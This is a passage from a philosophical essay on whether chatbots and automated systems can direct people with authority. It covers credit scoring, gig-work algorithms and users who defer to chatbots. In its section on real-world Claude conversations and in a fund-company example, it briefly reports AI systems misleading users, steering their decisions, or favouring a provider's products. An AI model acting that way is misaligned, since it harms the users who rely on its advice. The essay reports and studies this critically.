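On Darwall's account, a chatbot could make a demand only if it had standing to complain when people ignored the demand. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that machines cannot even make assertions, because asserting something involves being ready to answer for it.

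Sparrow and Flenady take this idea from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that someone who asserts a thing takes on responsibility for defending it and for acting consistently with it. He describes a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but shows no sign of grabbing a favourite toy and running. The child doesn't grasp what the words commit a speaker to. Most philosophers who have considered the matter think that machines cannot be morally responsible. If they are right, Sparrow and Flenady conclude, a machine's output is not testimony, and it gives people no reason to believe anything until a human vouches for it.

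The last step goes too far. Brandom also imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. He grants that we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, much as we might from a light sensor. Likewise, the patient could compare the chatbot's answers with her doctor's for a year and then rely on them. Sparrow and Flenady would say that she has then vouched for the chatbot herself and can't blame it if it turns out to be wrong. That is fair, but the chatbot's answers were still evidence for her belief, whoever is responsible for it.

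Their argument is much stronger when applied to directives. A blood-pressure monitor can provide evidence, but a directive depends on who issued it, and Owens holds that whoever issued it answers for the result. If nothing in the chatbot can answer for the result, its sentence "You must take one tablet every morning" can be useful evidence about the tablets without being a directive.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr imagines a future household assistant whose user is a vegan in Amsterdam. It tells him when a film starts in Hong Kong and suggests a lasagne recipe that isn't vegan. It also apologises and promises to find a better recipe. Löhr thinks the only words we have for such exchanges are the ones we use for human speech, and that these words bring commitments. If someone promises you a recipe, she owes it to you in particular. The manufacturer made no such promise,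 so Löhr doubts that treating it as the real speaker solves the problem. He thinks that either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility, and he prefers the broader notion.

Even if Löhr is right, the obligations in his examples fall only on the assistant. When the user makes a request, the assistant owes him a correct film time or a better recipe. This doesn't give the assistant a claim on the user, just as an adviser's duty of loyalty doesn't entitle him to direct his client.

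A user might try to create such a claim by typing "I promise to walk for half an hour every day, and you are to hold me to it." But if she is tired one day, she can ask the chatbot to release her, and if it refuses at first, she can rephrase the request or start a new conversation. A promise hardly binds her if she can release herself from it at will. It may still help her to walk more, but if so, the chatbot is helping her to keep a resolution of her own.

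### Blaming a system and answering to one

Some philosophers think that people could hold AI systems responsible, which might seem to bring these systems closer to having authority. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) discusses a proposal by the philosopher Christian List. He counts something as an agent in a minimal sense if it has representations of the world, goals, and the capacity to act on both. He suggests backing an AI system of this kind with assets or insurance, so that it or its legal representatives could pay fines and compensation for harm.

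Altehenger and Menges argue that we have some reason to blame AI systems too, because blame has useful effects, such as changing how an offender behaves in future, and blaming a machine could still have enough of them. They don't claim that the systems deserve to suffer, and they doubt that blame could hurt them. They treat whether a system is ever blameworthy as a separate question, so their argument avoids Strawson's objection that good effects don't show that anyone is to blame.

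But neither proposal gives a chatbot standing to hold its users to account. Parents scold toddlers, who are agents in List's minimal sense, and hope that it will do some good, but that doesn't entitle a toddler to demand an explanation from her parents. Similarly, a chatbot's insurance may pay a patient if the chatbot gives her a dangerous dose, but the insurance gives her no reason to reply if she ignores a correct dose and the chatbot writes, "You have let me down. Explain yourself."

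Sparrow and Flenady's main argument holds only as long as machines are not moral agents, so it might not apply to future systems. They think machines are not moral agents because we can make sense of remorse and punishment only in creatures with expressive faces and bodies, but they admit that this is controversial. Suppose a future system understood what it was committing itself to, kept its word even to its own disadvantage, and could recognise that it had treated someone badly. It would be hard to say that it could never have standing to complain just because it lacked an expressive face and body.

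Such a system would have Darwall's representative authority, so it could blame a bus driver for endangering her passengers. It could accept responsibility for directing others, as Adams requires of anyone with authority. If a restaurant made it head chef, the cooks might have to follow its orders. But the patient's human doctor has all these capacities and still has no authority over whether she takes her tablets, so a system that acquired them would have no authority over that either.

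### Directing people through a system

An organisation can use a system to direct people even if the system has no authority of its own. Suppose a warehouse company uses software to assign its staff to aisles, and a worker hears "Go to aisle 12" in her headset. She has to go, even if she thinks aisle 9 is busier, because she agreed in her contract to follow the company's instructions, and the company gives them through the software. Drivers must stop at a red light for a similar reason, though nobody thinks the lamp has authority over them.

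Perhaps no one at the company knows that the software has sent her to aisle 12. Rabanos and Spaić distinguish the intention to make a certain kind of thing, such as a rulebook, from the intention to give it a particular content. The company intends the software's assignments to bind its staff and has told them so, though it has no view about aisle 12. That seems to be enough for the assignment to bind her. In 2023 a councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an ordinance from his 49-word prompt and that the city council had adopted it without knowing this. The council's vote made it law. A Massachusetts bill that a state senator drafted with ChatGPT includes a clause attributing any errors to its human authors and not to the language model.

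An organisation cannot pass on more authority than it has. The warehouse company may send its worker to aisle 12, but it may not order her to take blood-pressure tablets, so its software may not either. A hospital may set the time when patients must stop eating before an operation, and it may send them that instruction through a chatbot. But it has no authority over whether a competent patient takes her tablets at home, so it cannot give its chatbot that authority.

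In *Automatic Authorities*, the political philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) separates three questions about using computers to exercise power over people: what the power is for, how people exercise it, and who exercises it. He thinks that good answers to the first two don't settle who may exercise it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google chose a design for contact-tracing apps that protected privacy but could not help the people who traced contacts by hand. Lazar argues that even if this was the right balance, public health authorities in democracies should have made the decision.

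In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) uses "authority" to mean the right to exercise power. This is wider than practical authority, since a company can exercise power by shaping what millions of people believe without putting any of them under a duty. Lazar also considers the power to bind people. He rejects the view that competence alone gives anyone a right to exercise power, and holds that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, which lets officials give people content-independent reasons to act.

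Lazar adds that people must be able to tell that the authorisation exists. He imagines a town whose computer secretly picks 100 residents to be litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. One of them tells you to pick up litter you didn't drop. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her authority, because nobody can check that she was authorised.

A hospital's chatbot could fail in the same way. Suppose it sends a patient two messages on the evening before her operation, "Eat nothing after midnight" and "Avoid salty food". The first conveys a decision the hospital was entitled to make about its schedule, while the second is general advice that she may ignore. If the messages look alike, she can't tell which one carries the hospital's authority. The hospital could fix this by marking its instructions as its own.

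Someone must also answer for the instructions. Sparrow and Flenady warn that organisations may hold people responsible for outputs those people could not have checked. A ward manager who has to approve hundreds of automated instructions in an hour isn't really vouching for them. On Owens's principle, the hospital should answer for the instructions, since it chose to direct people this way.

### How far is a chatbot like a human adviser?

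Doctors can lose their licences or be sued for careless advice. A chatbot has nothing of its own to lose, although its provider may. This difference matters a great deal to trust, because licensing helps patients find competent advisers and liability gives advisers a reason to take care. It matters less to an adviser's standing to direct people, because accountability for the results may be necessary for that standing but isn't enough. If a regulator licensed the chatbot and its provider insured it against every harmful answer, a patient could rely on it more confidently, but she would have no more duty to obey it than she has to obey her licensed and insured doctor.

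Loyalty is also mainly a matter of trust. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressure. That may be true of the software, but its provider has to make money. A fund company could offer a free chatbot that favours its own funds. Lazar describes how companies already use AI to tailor persuasive messages to individuals. A human adviser can be disloyal too, but his client can at least ask who pays him. On Raz's account, disloyalty can also defeat a claim to authority, though perfect loyalty doesn't establish one.

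Mutual recognition bears directly on standing. Sparrow and Flenady, again following Brandom, say that my claims carry weight with you only if I accept that you may challenge them, and that your agreement means something only because you could have disagreed. A doctor and her patient can criticise each other and apologise. When the patient lied about taking her tablets and fainted on the stronger dose, her doctor had a complaint against her. If she tells the same lie to a chatbot, she may get the same dangerous advice, but it is hard to see whom she has wronged. A nurse who reads the conversation and acts on it would have a complaint, but on the nurse's own behalf rather than the chatbot's.

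The patient can close the chatbot whenever she likes and ask a different one, without the embarrassment of facing a doctor whose advice she has ignored. This limits the chatbot's de facto authority, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has no right to direct her, since a soldier who could easily desert is still bound by his orders. And being the only source of medical advice for miles wouldn't give the chatbot that right, just as it doesn't give a paediatrician that right.

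A single chatbot can advise millions of people, which no doctor can do, and this affects how much people can trust a second opinion. If a doctor misunderstands a drug, her patients can ask a colleague who probably doesn't share the mistake. If a patient checks a chatbot's answer with a friend, the friend may have asked the same chatbot. Lange advises reconsidering when a comparable authority disagrees, but this helps only if the other authority is independent enough to disagree.

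Scale also raises Lazar's question about who should decide. Suppose ten million people a year ask the chatbot about chest pain, and its provider can adjust how readily it advises them to go to hospital. A change that sends one more person in a hundred will produce 100,000 extra visits a year. Some of those visits will save lives, and others will keep sicker people waiting. No single user would notice the change, but it affects everyone who depends on the hospitals, including people who have never used the chatbot. They have good reason to want a public body to set the limits. That body would need authority over the provider but not over the users, who would still be free to stay at home.

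## When does AI advice become a directive in practice?

A chatbot with no standing of its own can still direct people. Some users may treat its advice as binding, which would give it de facto authority over them. An institution may also attach consequences to ignoring its recommendations, so that people have to comply whatever they think of the chatbot.

### How commanding is a chatbot's advice?

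Chatbots often sound less commanding than people do. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) compared advice from four language models with advice on r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where users vote on one another's comments. The study used 11,565 posts from October 2025 to January 2026, each with at least one fairly long and well-liked comment. Van Nuenen gave each model only the text of each post and compared its answer with the top-voted comment.

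Van Nuenen used word lists to separate phrases that give someone permission to act, such as "you can leave", from phrases that affirm or sympathise, such as "you deserve better". Permission phrases outnumbered affirmation and sympathy by five to one in the top comments, but were outnumbered by about four to one in the models' answers.

The models mentioned "red flags" about as often as the commenters did, so they seem to have detected the problems. On 153 posts, at least 70% of the substantial comments leaned towards leaving the partner. The top comments on these posts scored 0.87 on van Nuenen's measure of how strongly advice favours leaving, while the models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. The models also scored lower on 891 posts that all four had classified as involving harm, averaging 0.39 compared with 0.64 for the top comments.

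These models were inexpensive, and stronger ones may write differently. Van Nuenen chose the forum because its advice is unusually blunt, and he doesn't claim the advice is better. The commenters agreed most on posts that fitted familiar stories, such as infidelity, and those posts were not necessarily the most serious.

Van Nuenen describes the forum as granting permission, but it doesn't do so in the way an authority would. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her that she was allowed to have friends and didn't need his permission to live her life. She was already free to see her friends, and the commenter could not have forbidden it, though being told so may have been what she most needed. A manager who tells an employee that she can go home early, by contrast, gives her a permission she didn't have.

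The study measures what advisers write, not what people do afterwards, so it gives no direct evidence of de facto authority. A gentle answer can have more of this authority than a blunt one if the reader does whatever it suggests. Tone also depends partly on instructions. In a test on 500 posts, van Nuenen told the models to reply as a commenter on the forum would, and this closed 38% of the gap in recommending that people leave. A provider could presumably make its chatbot even blunter, but that wouldn't give the chatbot a right to direct anyone.

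### Consulting a chatbot and letting it act

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked which AI advisers people would choose and how much they would let those advisers do. They recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain, measured their values with a questionnaire, and showed them three chatbots' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation.

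Suppose a participant's answers showed that she valued caring for others more than achievement. One chatbot told her to go to the party because it would show that she cared. Another told her to go because it would be good for her reputation. The third told her to stay at home because she would be a better friend in the long run if she didn't overextend herself.

Participants most often wanted to ask the chatbot that appealed to their values but recommended the other option. They chose it in 40% of cases, the chatbot that matched them on both in 31%, and the one that matched only the decision in 29%. This suggests that they wanted something to weigh against their own view, which is how people normally use advice. But the researchers inferred from the questionnaire which option each person's values favoured, and some participants may have agreed with the recommendation to stay at home.

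The participants then considered new tasks, for which they could turn down all three chatbots. They turned down all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult a chatbot, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The fairest comparison is between consulting and acting, because both involved the same six situations, while the drafting tasks were different.

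The 38% does not show resistance to taking orders. Someone who lets a chatbot send an apology in her name is letting it act for her, not command her, like a client who lets a manager trade her shares. Whether she allows this doesn't determine whether she follows its advice. The tasks were also hypothetical, so the experiment shows which kinds of help people say they would accept, not whether they would obey.

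### Users who ask a chatbot for permission

The best evidence that chatbots have some de facto authority comes from real conversations. *Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate and summarise the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the main model's ratings were within one step of people's ratings on a four-step scale.

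The researchers looked for what they call authority projection, in which a user treats Claude's guidance as superior or final. In mild cases, a user might call Claude the expert on a subject. In moderate cases, users regularly put its judgment above their own. In severe cases, users called it "Master" or "guru", asked "may I" before making basic decisions, and wanted it to command or punish them.

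Some of these users were probably playing. The summaries mention role play and computer code containing comments such as "Problem solved, my master". The researchers sorted 539 of the conversations by the role the user gave Claude. The most common role was an expert or mentor. In the next largest group, the user was instead giving Claude orders, and the rating model had included these conversations by mistake.

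A chatbot that a user calls "Master" has de facto authority over her only if she also does what it tells her. The researchers measured this separately, by looking for signs that people had acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't fit their own values. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. The researchers found such signs in 0.018% of conversations, which would be 18,000 a day at the 100 million daily conversations they use to illustrate the scale of chatbot use. The true number may be higher, since many people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot. The measure also leaves out people who obeyed and were happy with the result.

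Some conversations carried at least a moderate risk of misleading users or taking over their decisions. Among these, signs that this had happened were more common when users treated Claude as an authority. This is only a correlation, and people in a crisis may be more likely both to defer to Claude and to do things they regret. But since some users also asked Claude for permission, it is plausible that Claude has de facto authority over a small proportion of its users.

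It is doubtful that a user could give a chatbot the right to direct her by submitting to it. A promise to obey it would hardly bind her if she could cancel it at will, and Sharma and her colleagues' material gives another reason for doubt. Some users who regretted sending messages blamed the chatbot, in words the researchers paraphrase as "you made me do stupid things". A soldier might say the same of an officer, and on Owens's view the officer would have to answer for the order. But if a woman sends her former boyfriend a cruel message that a chatbot wrote, he can rightly complain to her. She may have a complaint against the provider, as a client has against a bad adviser, but she can't excuse herself to him by saying she was under orders.

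Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as bad in itself, and they note that treating doctors as authorities is common and appropriate. They studied whether chatbots leave people with false beliefs or lead them to act against their values, so their results can't show whether anyone had a duty to obey.

More data of the same kind wouldn't show it either. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, distinguish power that people believe is legitimate from power that is. Volkswagen and Enron both had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. They allow that public belief can be a rough guide to legitimacy, because people often have good reasons for accepting an institution. They think it is a worse guide for automated systems, because these look objective, their owners keep the details secret, and people stop questioning things they use every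 day. If that is right, growing deference to chatbots might only mean that people have stopped checking the answers.

### Is a credit score a decision?

An automated system can also affect people who never asked it for advice. The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan, based on how similar people have behaved. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

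SCHUFA was in effect claiming to be an adviser. This mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the lender had made the only decision, Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA.

The Court held that producing the score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time an applicant had a poor score. The judges also saw that under SCHUFA's argument, applicants couldn't get the score explained, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it, having decided nothing.

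Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. Under the ruling, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed to it, or a law with proper safeguards authorises it. The Court left the German judges to decide whether German law contained a valid authorisation, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

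The Court considered how much the score affected OQ, not whether anybody had to obey it, so its ruling doesn't show that advice becomes a directive once people rely on it heavily enough. The bank could have lent OQ the money without answering to SCHUFA, and nobody had told OQ to do anything. A decision in the Court's sense is an exercise of power over someone, which needn't involve telling that person what to do.

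*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. Being more obedient would not have helped her avoid the refusal.

Suppose OQ's bank has an app that tells her to close two credit cards if she wants a better score. She keeps the cards, and the bank refuses her a loan. Ignoring the advice lost her the loan, but the refusal isn't a penalty for ignoring it, because the bank would still have refused if she had closed both cards and her score had stayed low. The bank might be wrong to rely on the score, and she might have a right to an explanation, but she had no duty to close the cards.

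### Software that assigns work

Some companies use software to direct workers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes how companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to assign tasks, set pay and fire people. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, and the companies typically treat them as self-employed.

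An app can present an instruction as an offer. Suppose it shows a courier a delivery to the top of an icy hill, with buttons to accept or decline. If she can decline and receive the next delivery as usual, it is an offer. If declining lowers her rating, and the company suspends couriers with low ratings, it is much more like an instruction, although her screen looks the same. Workers interviewed by Human Rights Watch for *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) said that ratings, bonuses and other pressures had pushed them into accepting unsafe work.

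Missing out on a bonus is not necessarily a sanction. A courier company may pay extra for riding on icy roads because few people want to do it, and a courier who stays at home then just earns less. Missing the bonus is more like a sanction if the company treats staying at home as a failing that she has to explain.

Owens contrasts chauffeurs, who take orders, with cab drivers, who don't. A company that calls its couriers self-employed but directs them closely is treating them as chauffeurs while accepting little more responsibility than a cab passenger would. The EU's Platform Work Directive is meant to prevent this. (A "directive" here is an EU law that requires member states to change their own laws.) According to Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that she is an employee, whatever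 her contract says, unless the platform proves otherwise.

The presumption is there to protect the courier, though it may seem to reward the platform. On Adams's account, an employer's authority comes from the employee's agreement, and a courier who signed up as self-employed never agreed to take orders. It would be strange if a company could gain authority over her by giving her orders until a court intervened. But the presumption makes the company answer for directing her, and it doesn't imply that she was wrong to turn down orders.

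The Directive also regulates the software. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, workers gain the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Human Rights Watch adds that the Directive bans firing by algorithm. An app can still assign deliveries, but a person has to decide whether to dismiss a courier who won't make them. The Directive thus separates directing people from holding them to account, as the invented air traffic system does.

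Most governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for writing these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report citing a count by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the Directive in place, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to court and seek fines. Couriers in countries that missed the deadline may have to wait for a dependable right to human review.

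At the end of its 2026 session, California's legislature passed SB 947, which would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). If a system was the main basis for such a decision, a person would have to review and corroborate it. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) adds that workers could ask to see the data behind the decision. By 3 September the bill had gone to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reports that he objected to that bill's notification rules, which he said applied even to businesses using "the most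 innocuous tools".

A ban on relying solely on software is easy to evade if a manager can approve each dismissal in ten seconds. The SCHUFA judges faced a similar problem, since a bank that nearly always follows the score is hardly making its own decision. This is why the requirement to corroborate is the more important part of the California bill. Suppose software recommends firing a warehouse worker because she ignored 40 instructions in a week. A manager who asks her about it, rather than only reading the recommendation, may learn that a chemical spill had blocked the aisle, which the software had no data on.

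The bill does not change the company's right to direct its staff. The company's software could still send the worker to aisle 12, and she would still have to go. If she didn't, the bill would only require a person to confirm that she deserved to be punished.

### What chatbot providers do to their users

Chatbot providers can also act against users. They can have a chatbot refuse a request or end a conversation, and they can suspend an account or report someone to the police. If the chatbot has just given the user advice, any of these can look like a penalty for ignoring it.

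Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to get blood-pressure tablets without a prescription. It refuses to help and advises him to see a doctor. The chatbot would have refused even if he had followed all its previous advice. He can then lose the conversation by repeatedly typing insults, but the provider does nothing if he never sees a doctor.

Suspending an account can be a sanction. Suppose a woman uses a chatbot to write emails that trick pensioners out of their savings. The chatbot warns her that this is fraud and that she should stop, but she carries on, and the provider closes her account. If she accepted terms of use that forbid fraud, the provider may hold her to them. She would have broken those terms even without the warning, which matters only as evidence that she knew she was committing fraud. If she had ignored the chatbot's advice about her own pension, she would have broken no rule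 against fraud.

A report to the police is more like a doctor's warning about an unsafe bus driver. Suppose a user writes that he is going to stab his brother tonight, and the chatbot urges him to give the knife to a neighbour. He refuses, and the provider's staff call the police. They call to protect his brother, and would have had the same reason to do so if the chatbot had not given that advice. His refusal makes the threat more credible, but the staff aren't punishing him for disobeying the chatbot.

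A provider can have some practical authority over how people use its service because they agreed to its terms. "Stop sending abuse or this conversation will end" could be a directive if the provider has adopted it to apply those terms. To enforce the chatbot's medical advice, the provider would have to go further, for instance by suspending patients who admitted that they had stopped taking their tablets. It might try to justify this with a clause requiring users to follow all medical advice. But a clause that few people read would be a very weak basis for authority over users' bodies, and users could escape that authority by closing their accounts.

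Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that the rules companies write for their models increasingly work like public rules about what people may say and find out, though the public never authorised the companies to make them. Some companies have responded by imitating public institutions. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions, much as a court does. Abiri thinks such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't justify the company having this power at all.

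He seems right about rules that limit what millions of people can read about an election or a disease. His objection is weaker against a rule that bars people from using a chatbot for fraud, which the law forbids anyway. Users need a way to appeal under both kinds of rule. Abiri values appeals mainly because they help people accept power as rightful, and Stone and Mittelstadt would reply that acceptance doesn't make power rightful. But appeals also correct mistakes. If a novelist loses her account over a murder scene, for example, a reviewer can read the rest of the chapter and restore her account.

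### Four questions to ask

Four questions help to tell whether someone is treating a system's output as a directive:

1. Who issues it?
2. What happens if the person ignores it?
3. Who imposes that consequence?
4. To whom can the person appeal?

The table applies them to some of the cases above, with the details of the appeals filled in for illustration.

| Output | Who issues it? | What happens if the person ignores it? | Who imposes that? | Who hears an appeal? |
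|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's "You must take one tablet every morning" | Nobody who can bind the patient | Her blood pressure may stay high | Nobody | Nobody, as there is no decision to appeal against |
| A low credit score | The agency, to the bank | The bank may lose money on the loan, and the applicant has nothing to ignore | Nobody | The agency or a data protection authority, if the applicant disputes the score |
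| A delivery that a courier may decline only at the cost of her rating | The platform | She may lose her account | The platform | A human reviewer, where the law requires one |
| "Go to aisle 12" | The warehouse company, through its software | She may get a warning | Her manager | A more senior manager, and perhaps a tribunal |
| "Stop sending abuse or this conversation will end" | The provider, under its terms of use | The user loses the conversation | The provider | The provider's staff, if it allows appeals |

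Advice becomes a directive only if somebody imposes a consequence on the person for not complying. The patient's high blood pressure doesn't turn the chatbot's advice into a directive, because nobody imposed it. The subject of an appeal is often the best clue. Someone who challenges a credit score argues that the score is wrong or that the agency shouldn't have used her data. A courier who challenges a suspension may argue that she was entitled to refuse the icy hill, and she would need that argument only if the platform thought she had to accept.

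The questions don't settle whether the issuer has the right to direct anyone. Suppose a bus company gives its drivers a health chatbot and lets managers read the conversations. The chatbot advises a driver to take blood-pressure tablets. She doesn't take them, her manager takes her off the road, and she appeals. If the company shows that she had a dangerous blood-pressure reading and says it would have done the same if she had taken the tablets and they hadn't worked, it is protecting its passengers. If her blood pressure is normal and the company says only that she ignored the chatbot, it has treated the advice as a directive. It would then have to show that it had the right to tell her which medicines to take, and her contract to drive a bus probably doesn't give it that right.
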